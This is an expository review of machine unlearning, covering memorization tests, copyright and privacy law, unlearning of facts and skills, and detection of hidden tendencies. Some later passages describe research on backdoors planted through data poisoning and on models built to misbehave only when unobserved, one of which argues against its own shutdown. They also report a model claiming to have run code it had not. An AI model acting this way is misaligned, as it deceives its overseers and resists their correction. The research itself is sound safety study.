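Some passages are so predictable that a model can complete them without having seen them. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving an earlier method that searches for a short prompt to make a model produce a given sentence. That method had "extracted" a famous remark by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but it worked equally well on a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended.

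Their remedy is to score similar texts that the model can't have trained on. Let $s$ be the passage in question and $W_1, \dots, W_N$ the comparison passages. Then

$$\hat p(s) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : \text{score}(W_i) \ge \text{score}(s)\}}{N+1}$$

If four of 999 comparison passages score at least as high as $s$, the value is 5/1,000. If $s$ were another unseen passage of the same kind, a value that low would occur at most 0.5% of the time.

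They applied this to OLMo 2, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cut-off and 5,000 from after it. With ten-token suffixes, greedy decoding completed 7.5% of the training passages, compared with an expected 1.8% of unseen ones. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. A forgetting score based on short snippets therefore shouldn't be expected to reach zero.

The test protects against false claims of memorization but not against false claims of forgetting, which are the main worry when evaluating unlearning.

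For single books, the researchers compared each with a later book by the same author, after removing passages that quoted older texts. They counted a passage as memorized if the model gave it a higher probability than any passage in the later book. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But passages that would almost certainly come out word for word within 100,000 attempts each made up only 12.3% of the book, or 18.7% counting near copies.

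Much of the remainder has extremely low probabilities. A passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$ would take about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts to produce, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second. The model still assigns it a higher probability than comparable unseen prose. The threshold is based on only one later book, which is limited evidence, but the result doesn't depend on borderline cases alone. If a passage had to be 100,000 times more probable than the threshold, 55.6% of the tested book would still qualify.

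So a developer could make it impractical to extract any of *The Da Vinci Code* from a model and still leave more than half of the book detectable in the weights. Whether that is enough is largely a legal question.

### What each legal interest requires

| Interest | What has to go | Test that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright in what the model writes | The text and close imitations of it, in the output | Extraction of near copies within a realistic number of attempts |
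| Copyright in the model itself, if it counts as a copy | The text in the weights | Its probability compared with that of similar unseen text |
| Protection of personal data | The fact, in any wording | Questions, elicitation and, where people can get at the weights, relearning |

Copyright protects expression, not facts. A model can say that a novel is about a murder in the Louvre, or name the hero's friends, without copying the author's prose. A test of whether the model still knows about the book is therefore stricter than copyright requires. "Who's Harry Potter", for example, tried to make a model forget who Harry's friends are, which goes well beyond what an author could demand over copied text. An exact-match test is too lenient, though, because a close imitation can also infringe.

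#### Is the model itself a copy?

Courts have given different answers. In November 2025, the Regional Court of Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, over the lyrics of nine songs. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics in response to simple prompts. The court held that the output infringed copyright and that the lyrics memorized in the model were themselves copies. It considered it irrelevant that the weights store the text only as numbers from which the model calculates probabilities. Ahmed and colleagues noted in January 2026 that the judgment was under appeal.

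A week before the Munich judgment, the High Court in London reached a different conclusion in Getty Images v Stability AI, a case about the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claims about training and outputs during the trial, so the remaining question was whether the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had imported into the UK. The judge decided it wasn't, because the model's weights neither store nor reproduce the photographs. Getty later received permission to appeal.

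The two decisions rest partly on different facts. The Munich court considered song lyrics that a model had reproduced almost unchanged, while the London court found that the model in its case held no copies. Someone could accept both decisions by treating a model as a copy of only the works it has memorized. The book studies support that view, since the same Llama model holds nearly all of one novel and almost nothing of another.

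If the Munich reasoning stands, stopping recitation isn't enough, because a refusal or filter changes only the output and leaves the copy in the model. To remove the copy, the developer would have to lower the text's probability to roughly that of comparable unseen text. For *The Da Vinci Code*, the relevant figure would be closer to the 68.5% than to the 12.3%. No court has adopted such a threshold, and a judge might well decide that a passage nobody could ever extract is of no legal interest.

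The two US court decisions that Ahmed and colleagues describe found that training can be fair use, an exception that allows some unlicensed copying. Neither group of plaintiffs had shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their works. Cooper and colleagues, in their study of 200 books, argue that a model which has memorized much of a book could be a derivative work of it. If a developer publishes the weights, every download might then count as distributing a copy. The argument would lead to harsher treatment of open models than closed ones, though Cooper and colleagues see no good policy reason for that.

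#### Personal data

With personal data, the harm comes from revealing the fact, whatever the wording. A person who wants their address forgotten gains nothing if the model stops quoting the web page it came from but still gives the address in a new sentence. All the measures of verbatim recitation can fall to zero while the model continues to reveal the address.

Personal details are often short, but we can still test whether a model has memorized them. A ten-token snippet of an encyclopedia is easy to guess, but the chance of guessing a random seven-digit number is one in ten million, so a model that gives the right number 1% of the time isn't guessing. Hayes and colleagues add that people can often check a phone or card number by other means, so an attacker can use a correct answer even if it appears only once in many attempts.

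The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, it must be very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in its training set directly, or obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. The assessment has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

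This comes close to requiring resistance to elicitation. For a model with published weights, the reasonably likely means would probably also include fine-tuning, so the model would have to resist relearning as well. Because the opinion is about what people can get out of a model, a company would have to show that suppression holds up against those means, and a drop in ROUGE-L wouldn't show that. The opinion doesn't require a retrained reference model.

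#### What unlearning can offer

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) argues that unlearning serves both interests less well than lawmakers may hope. The paper distinguishes removing the influence of particular training data from suppressing particular outputs, and points out that neither guarantees the other.

Removing a novel from the training data doesn't stop a model from writing something close to it. Reviews, quotations and fan fiction remain in the data, and the model may combine what it learned from them into a recognizable imitation. A filter can catch some of these imitations, but whether two works are substantially similar in the legal sense is a judgment that can't be reduced to a simple calculation of overlap.

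Stopping a model from reciting a text doesn't guarantee privacy either, because the model can still infer personal details from other documents or from what a user supplies in the prompt. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues also stress that a model is different from its outputs, and that its outputs are different from what people do with them, so changing the model is an indirect way to prevent harmful use.

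Their argument is strongest against treating unlearning as sufficient on its own. It does not rule out a company using unlearning alongside filters and claiming only what each one does.

### Changing only the tokens that carry the fact

If the target is a fact, most of the words in a sentence stating it are irrelevant. *What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, October 2026) gives the example "Stephen King's first published novel is *Carrie*." Only "Carrie" reveals the answer, yet most unlearning methods act on every token. Such knowledge tokens made up about 9% of the original model's responses to RWKU's questions about people to be forgotten.

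They define the target as the model's distribution over next tokens at the point where the answer begins:

$$K_\theta(z_{t_0}) = p_\theta(\cdot \mid z_{t_0})$$

where $z_{t_0}$ is the question and the response up to that point. Ideally, this distribution would match that of a model retrained without the data. Without such a model, their method, KARU, uses reinforcement learning with a reward for each token. On questions about the person to be forgotten, knowledge tokens get −1, words that belong to a refusal get +1, and the rest get 0. A second term raises the entropy at the knowledge tokens. To protect other knowledge, training draws more often on retain examples whose representations lie close to the forget set.

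The table shows results on RWKU for Llama 3 8B. All scores measure word overlap with the right answer, so lower is better in the first three columns and higher is better in the last. RULE is an earlier method that rewards whole responses.

| Method | Fill in the blank | Direct questions | Adversarial prompts | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.6 | 70.3 | 74.7 | 87.6 |
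| NPO | 38.7 | 22.9 | 33.0 | 72.1 |
| RULE | 32.7 | 23.7 | 41.1 | 71.9 |
| KARU | 22.5 | 11.2 | 34.0 | 71.1 |

KARU roughly halved the score on direct questions with little additional loss of neighbouring facts. It did no better than NPO against adversarial prompts, which suggests that the gain came more from changing the model's answers to direct questions than from removing its knowledge. The reward for refusals also supports this interpretation.

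Another observation in the paper supports this reading. Unlearning mainly disturbs the first token of a name and leaves the later tokens largely unaffected, so someone who supplies the first token might get the rest of the name.

The entropy term is reasonable because the original model's average entropy at knowledge tokens was 1.42 on real facts and 3.96 on 50 invented facts it couldn't have learned. But the term has no set stopping level, so it could raise entropy too far, as could other methods that flatten a model's predictions.

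Targeting only the tokens that carry facts suits a request about personal data, because the rest of the sentence harms nobody, but it would leave most of the wording of a copyrighted text intact. If about one token in ten carries a fact, a model that changed only those tokens would still reproduce about 45 tokens of a 50-token passage, which would count as a near copy under a tolerance of five tokens.

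## Can a skill or a behavioural tendency be unlearned like a fact?

To make a model forget where someone was born, developers can target the one word in a sentence that names the birthplace. They also want to remove hazardous skills and bad habits, which many researchers also call unlearning, but no single word contains the ability to write a computer program or the habit of flattering users.

| Target | Example | When the model has forgotten it |
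|---|---|---|
| Fact: one answer | The invented composer Edda Lorne was born in Tartu | It answers questions about her birthplace no better than a model that never learned it |
| Skill: success on an open-ended range of tasks | Writing Python programs | It does no better than a model without the skill on new tasks of the same kind |
| Disposition: how often the model does something it is able to do | Praising bad ideas | It does so no more often than a stated rate in realistic situations |

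Skills and dispositions are both averages. If $T$ is a distribution of tasks and $C$ a distribution of situations, then

$$\text{skill} = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\text{success}(t)\big], \qquad \text{disposition} = \Pr_{c \sim C}\big(\text{behaviour occurs in } c\big)$$

Someone has to choose $T$ and $C$, and the result says little about tasks or situations outside them.

Skills and dispositions also need opposite kinds of test. An evaluator testing for a skill should try to get the best performance from the model, because one reliable way of getting good results is enough to show that the model has the skill. The same help would spoil a test for a disposition. If a novelist asks for a villain's insults and the model writes them, that shows it can insult people, but not that it insults users unprompted.

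### Does WMDP measure a dangerous skill?

Each WMDP question has one right answer, but the danger is what someone could do with the model's help, so *The WMDP Benchmark* calls its questions a proxy. Experts wrote them about precursors, neighbours and components of the knowledge that is too dangerous to publish. According to the paper, a model that scores low probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse. A model that scores high isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a plan.

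*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, lists several questions to ask about a benchmark: whether its tasks cover the domain, whether its scores relate as expected to scores on similar and different abilities, and whether those scores predict what happens in use.

When the WMDP benchmark was being built, experts removed 122 biosecurity questions that contained sensitive information, and the researchers kept these as a private test. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. Unlearning therefore also affected knowledge of hazardous facts outside the public test. But both sets of questions test knowledge rather than its use, so they can't show whether a model's score predicts what it could help someone do.

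*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) likewise warns that higher accuracy on WMDP's chemistry questions does not by itself demonstrate an operational chemical-weapons capability. For biology, the report also considers agentic tests, refusal tests, and evidence on how much the model helps people.

The cybersecurity questions come closer to testing a skill. In the first version of WMDP, 1,090 of the 2,225 cybersecurity questions involved reviewing assembly code or functions, or dissecting network packets. These require some reasoning, though the model still only has to pick an answer.

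A low score is also weaker evidence of safety than the paper suggests. An unlearned model may still hold knowledge the test no longer detects, and a model that can search the web can look up information it doesn't remember.

#### What unlearning did to the scores

The first version of the paper used CUT, a forerunner of RMU. CUT computes its direction by comparing the activations for "You are a novice at" a topic with those for "You are an expert at" it, while RMU draws its direction at random. The table compares CUT with three earlier methods and includes scores on MT-Bench, which rates conversation.

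| Test | Zephyr 7B, original | Zephyr, LLMU | Zephyr, SCRUB | Zephyr, SSD | Zephyr, CUT | Yi 34B, original | Yi, CUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 65.5% | 59.5% | 45.2% | 55.2% | 29.3% | 76.3% | 30.9% |
| Cybersecurity | 42.9% | 38.2% | 38.4% | 34.0% | 24.9% | 45.8% | 29.2% |
| MMLU | 58.5% | 45.2% | 53.7% | 41.5% | 57.0% | 72.9% | 69.0% |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 | 1.00 | 7.09 | 5.48 | 7.20 | 7.65 | 7.11 |

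LLMU comes from research on unlearning harmful behaviour. When it was used to remove hazardous knowledge, it ruined the model's ability to hold a conversation and left most of that knowledge in place. A method that can unlearn a behaviour may therefore not work on a body of knowledge.

CUT seems to have lowered Zephyr's MMLU score by only 1.5 points, but that score is an average over 57 subjects. If two subjects each fell by 30 points and the rest stayed the same, an equally weighted average would drop by only about one point. CUT's losses were similarly concentrated. It preserved accuracy in college biology and college computer science, but accuracy fell greatly in virology and computer security, the two subjects closest to the hazardous material, and a nursing student or a network administrator would notice the loss.

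The researchers suggest giving approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, access to the original model. They left chemistry out of their unlearning experiments because they were less sure the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability.

### Removing coding, mathematics or a language

Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, tried to remove Python coding, school mathematics, and reading comprehension in each of seven languages. They used MBPP, a set of short programming problems, for coding and GSM8K, a set of word problems, for mathematics. When trying to remove one of these two skills from the model, they aimed to preserve the other.

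Their first method, Neuron Adjust, changes how strongly individual neurons respond while the model is running. It first measures each neuron's usual values on both kinds of problem. If a new value $v$ looks more typical of the unwanted skill, the method will probably replace it with

$$v' = \mu_r - \sigma_r\,\frac{v - \mu_f}{\sigma_f}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation, with $f$ for the skill to forget and $r$ for the one to retain. A value two standard deviations above the forget mean thus ends up two below the retain mean. The method leaves the neuron in place because many neurons serve both skills. Some that responded to programming keywords also responded to numbers.

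The second method, Key Space Detection, performed better. It records the activations for problems that use the unwanted skill and draws a box around them, extending a set number of standard deviations on each side. In the last layer of Llama 3 8B, a box of 15 to 20 standard deviations contained nearly all the mathematics problems and none of the coding ones. If a new question falls inside the box, the system returns "Your query is not valid." instead of an answer. On most tasks, performance on the unwanted skill fell by over 80%, while performance on other skills and MMLU fell by less than 10%.

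This method is a filter that reads activations, so the skill is still in the weights. The separation between the two boxes also comes from two datasets with very different formats. A harder test would hide a calculation inside a request for a cooking plan, or ask for a program that solves a word problem.

*Reveal and Release* (2025) trains a model to forget how to code. Because collecting examples of a skill is expensive, it takes only the problem statements from MBPP, has the model write the solutions, and uses these as the forget set. With GSM8K as the retain set, the share of MBPP+ problems the model solved at the first attempt fell to zero, while its mathematical ability survived. The paper describes this as near-complete removal of coding ability.

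A score of zero is a more reasonable target here than on a multiple-choice test, since nobody writes a working program by luck. Both papers use MBPP+ as a further check, but it is a weak test of forgetting. It has 35 times as many test cases as MBPP, which makes it harder for a faulty program to pass. That helps to prove that a model can code, but it can only make forgetting look more complete. The evaluator needs different tasks, such as finding a bug, explaining what a function does, or writing in another programming language.

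*Dissecting Language Models* (2024) removes skills by deleting neurons. It notes that its pruned model may have lost its knowledge of programming, or only the ability to handle prompts in the usual format of coding problems. The method also requires a dataset that neatly captures the skill, and such a dataset often doesn't exist.

Fine-tuning could help tell the two apart. Deeb and Roger's split test doesn't suit a skill like programming, but an evaluator can limit how much the training can teach. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. A hundred 16-bit parameters hold at most 1,600 bits, far too little to encode the ability to program. If training that few parameters restored an unlearned model's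 coding ability, the skill must already have been in the weights.

### Skills that outlast the examples that taught them

Suppose a company trains its model on worked solutions to mathematics problems, which it took from a competitor's model without permission. The company later has to make its model unlearn the solutions, and the model stops solving those problems. *Position* argues that this is little proof of unlearning, because the model may have learned a way of reasoning from the solutions that it still uses on other problems. It calls an ability a derived capability if it plausibly came from training on the forget set and extends beyond the examples in that set.

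Some invented figures show what to test:

| Model | Problems from the solutions | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 95% | 70% |
| After unlearning | 3% | 68% |
| Retrained without the solutions | 55% | 50% |

The unlearned model does far worse than the retrained one on the forget-set problems, which suggests refusal or suppression. On new problems, it has kept 18 of the 20 points that the solutions added. It would still pass a benchmark that measured only the first column. If the retrained model had also scored 70% on new problems, the skill would have come from other data, and the unlearned model should keep it.

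The same drop in a model's mathematics score can therefore be judged in opposite ways. It counts as damage in the coding experiments, but the company with the stolen solutions has to remove part of that mathematical ability, even though customers will find the model less useful. *Position* accepts this consequence and says that a method designed to preserve such an ability isn't unlearning as the paper defines it.

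The argument needs a reference model, and *Position* suggests using the last checkpoint from before the solutions entered training if full retraining is impractical. But a retrained reference may have a feature that the original model lacked. *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) proves that deleting even a tiny share of the data can cause this.

In their example, one clue predicts the right label throughout the data. A second clue is right for the retained examples and wrong for the few deleted ones, and the researchers scale it so that the two effects cancel. A model trained on all the data relies on the first clue. When the model is retrained without the deleted examples, the second clue becomes useful, and the model relies mainly on it.

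In one experiment, image classifiers were tested after 20% of the training data was deleted. Each model's internal features were frozen, and a new output layer was trained to recognize flowers. The retrained model reached 90.3% and the original 89.7%, while eight unlearning methods ranged from 75.5% to 89.7%. The figures may differ for a language model that learned mathematics, but the experiment shows that an unlearned model can do worse than a retrained one when both learn a new task.

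### Dangerous skills from harmless parts

Some skills don't depend on any particular set of examples. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that knowledge is often fairly localized, whereas a capability arises when a model combines many pieces of knowledge, perhaps from different fields, each of which may be harmless on its own. For example, a model that has lost its examples of security exploits might still build a new exploit from basic programming concepts. They conclude that unlearning is more promising for removing data than for controlling capabilities.

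WMDP rests on a more optimistic view: a cyberweapon needs several components, so removing knowledge of some of them should reduce the danger. Both views can be right in different cases. If a task has $n$ necessary steps and the model gets step $i$ right with probability $p_i$, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability

$$P = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

If a task has ten independent steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the task about 35% of the time. If unlearning cuts its success on one step to 10%, the completion rate falls to about 4%. But if the model can work out that step from general knowledge 70% of the time, the rate rises again to about 27%.

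How well a skill can be unlearned depends largely on whether the model can work around the missing knowledge. A programmer can often rediscover a technique by reasoning and running code, but a practical detail that someone found through years of laboratory work is harder to derive. A test of unlearning should therefore give the model whole tasks and let it use its remaining knowledge, because questions about the removed knowledge alone would not reveal a workaround.

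Barez and colleagues offer mainly a conceptual argument. They suggest, for instance, that unlearning one route to a dangerous substance could lead a model to routes that are harder to detect, but they give no experimental evidence. Their point about defensive knowledge is easier to support. A model that no longer understands security flaws may fail to avoid them in the code it writes, and CUT lowered accuracy in computer security.

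### Unlearning toxic or harmful responses

Researchers have also applied unlearning to toxic writing. Barez and colleagues describe work with task vectors, here taken from a copy of the model trained on toxic text:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{toxic}} - \theta)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. They report that this reduced toxicity, including in a version that trains only a small number of added weights. *Dissecting Language Models* deletes neurons that matter more for toxic comments than for other text.

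With either result, the model may still be able to write an insult, and often it should be. A model that helps moderators has to recognize abuse, and one that helps historians may have to quote it. A model retrained without any toxic text might be politer but would probably be worse at both jobs, so it is a doubtful standard to aim for. For a disposition, the evaluator should measure how often the model produces abuse in ordinary and heated conversations, and check separately that it still understands abuse.

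The clearest cases are behaviours that someone planted. In data poisoning, an attacker adds training examples that make a model misbehave, for example whenever a certain phrase appears. The forget set is exactly the poisoned examples, and a model retrained without them lacks the behaviour. *Position* cites research by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the effects of poisoning, across several attacks and kinds of model. To detect this failure, an evaluator has to trigger the behaviour and count how often it occurs, because asking the model to repeat the poisoned examples would not reveal it.

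### How many trials does a rare tendency need?

Suppose an evaluator runs an unlearned model in 300 realistic conversations and never sees the unwanted behaviour. With 95% confidence, the highest rate compatible with this result is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%$$

At that rate, a million uses of a service would produce about 10,000 cases. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials with no cases.

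A clean result on a small test is also weak evidence that unlearning changed anything if the misbehaviour was already rare. If the original model misbehaved in one conversation in 1,000, it would have a 74% chance of showing no misbehaviour in 300 trials.

These figures also assume that the test conversations resemble real ones. A model might always misbehave in one situation that makes up 0.01% of use, or 100 conversations in a million. A random sample of 300 conversations would miss that situation 97% of the time. If the evaluator writes the test conversations and doesn't think of that situation, even three million trials won't reveal the misbehaviour.

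### Finding hidden tendencies by training few parameters

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, propose a test that doesn't require knowing the situation. They fine-tune a small share of a model's parameters on blatant examples of a behaviour and see how readily the model picks it up. If it already has the tendency somewhere, it should need less training than a model without it. Their score is

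$$R = \frac{e(M_p)}{e(M_1)}$$

where $e$ is a judge's rating of how much the behaviour appears, $M_p$ is the model after training a share $p$ of the trainable parameters, and $M_1$ is the model after training all of them.

Researchers first built five models that behave badly only when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) indicates that nobody reviews the answers. One fails to mention obvious dangers, for example, and another argues against its own shutdown. Each had a twin trained to always behave well. Ten kinds of attack, with 100 responses each, failed to distinguish the models from their twins. Training 5% of the parameters on 450 examples distinguished every model from its twin. Neither model in a pair learned from the examples when too few parameters were trained, and both did when too many were.

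When the five models were compared with one another, without the twins, all but the one that leaves long tasks unfinished learned their own hidden behaviour most readily. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) suggests caution with such purpose-built models in general, because narrow fine-tuning may not be a realistic substitute for ordinary training.

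Kane and colleagues also tested tendencies that nobody had deliberately trained into a model. Gemma 3 27B sometimes writes as if in distress after several turns of conversation. It learned this style with 15–25% of the parameters in a LoRA add-on, while two other models stayed far below their full level. Gemma needed more parameters to learn to answer in Greek or to mention birds constantly. These comparisons make it unlikely that Gemma learns every style easily or that every model learns this one easily.

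The evidence for Qwen3.6 is weaker. This model sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5% of the parameters trained, $R$ was 0.64 for this behaviour, but zero for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs. Safety training probably targets the last two most strongly, which may be why the model is slow to learn them. Running the same test on a model that never fabricates results would show whether that is the reason.

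The method also requires examples of the suspected behaviour and doesn't reveal what triggers that behaviour, and its rates of false alarms and misses are unknown. Kane and colleagues didn't try it on models that had unlearned a tendency, though that would be a natural use. If such a model regained the tendency much faster than a model that never had it, the unlearning would only have hidden the tendency.

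### Unlearning a tendency or training a different one?

Unlearning a fact leaves a model with no answer to give, but a model that unlearns flattery still has to respond to a bad business plan. If it praises such plans less often, it has to criticize, hedge or decline more often. We can't tell from its responses alone whether the developer removed flattery or taught frankness, and for most users the difference wouldn't matter.

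The difference is clearest when the tendency has a known source. Earlier research found that fine-tuning models on insecure code made them hostile to people on unrelated questions. Unlearning should return the rate of hostile answers to its level before the fine-tuning. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, suggests that restricting the trainable parameters forces the model's general character to change, because the model can't learn the narrow skill alone. The effect was strongest when the trainable add-on to the model was of intermediate size. If this is right, a test that trains few parameters could sometimes create the tendency it is meant to detect, so the control models are essential.

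Flattery has no single source, since a chat model may pick it up from countless conversations in its pretraining data and from later training on the preferences of people who like agreeable answers. A model from before that later training isn't a useful baseline, because it doesn't yet behave like an assistant and will continue a text in almost any tone. Barez and colleagues argue that a model's values emerge from its wider knowledge and abilities, so removing selected knowledge can't reliably change them.

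For tendencies like this, the developer has to choose a target rate and defend it, much as with any other training goal. Others can check a claim such as "the model praises a flawed plan in fewer than 2% of these 5,000 conversations, down from 30%". Saying that the model "has unlearned flattery" adds to that claim only if the developer also shows that the habit is no easier to restore in this model than to induce in a comparable model that never had it, and such a model may be hard to find.
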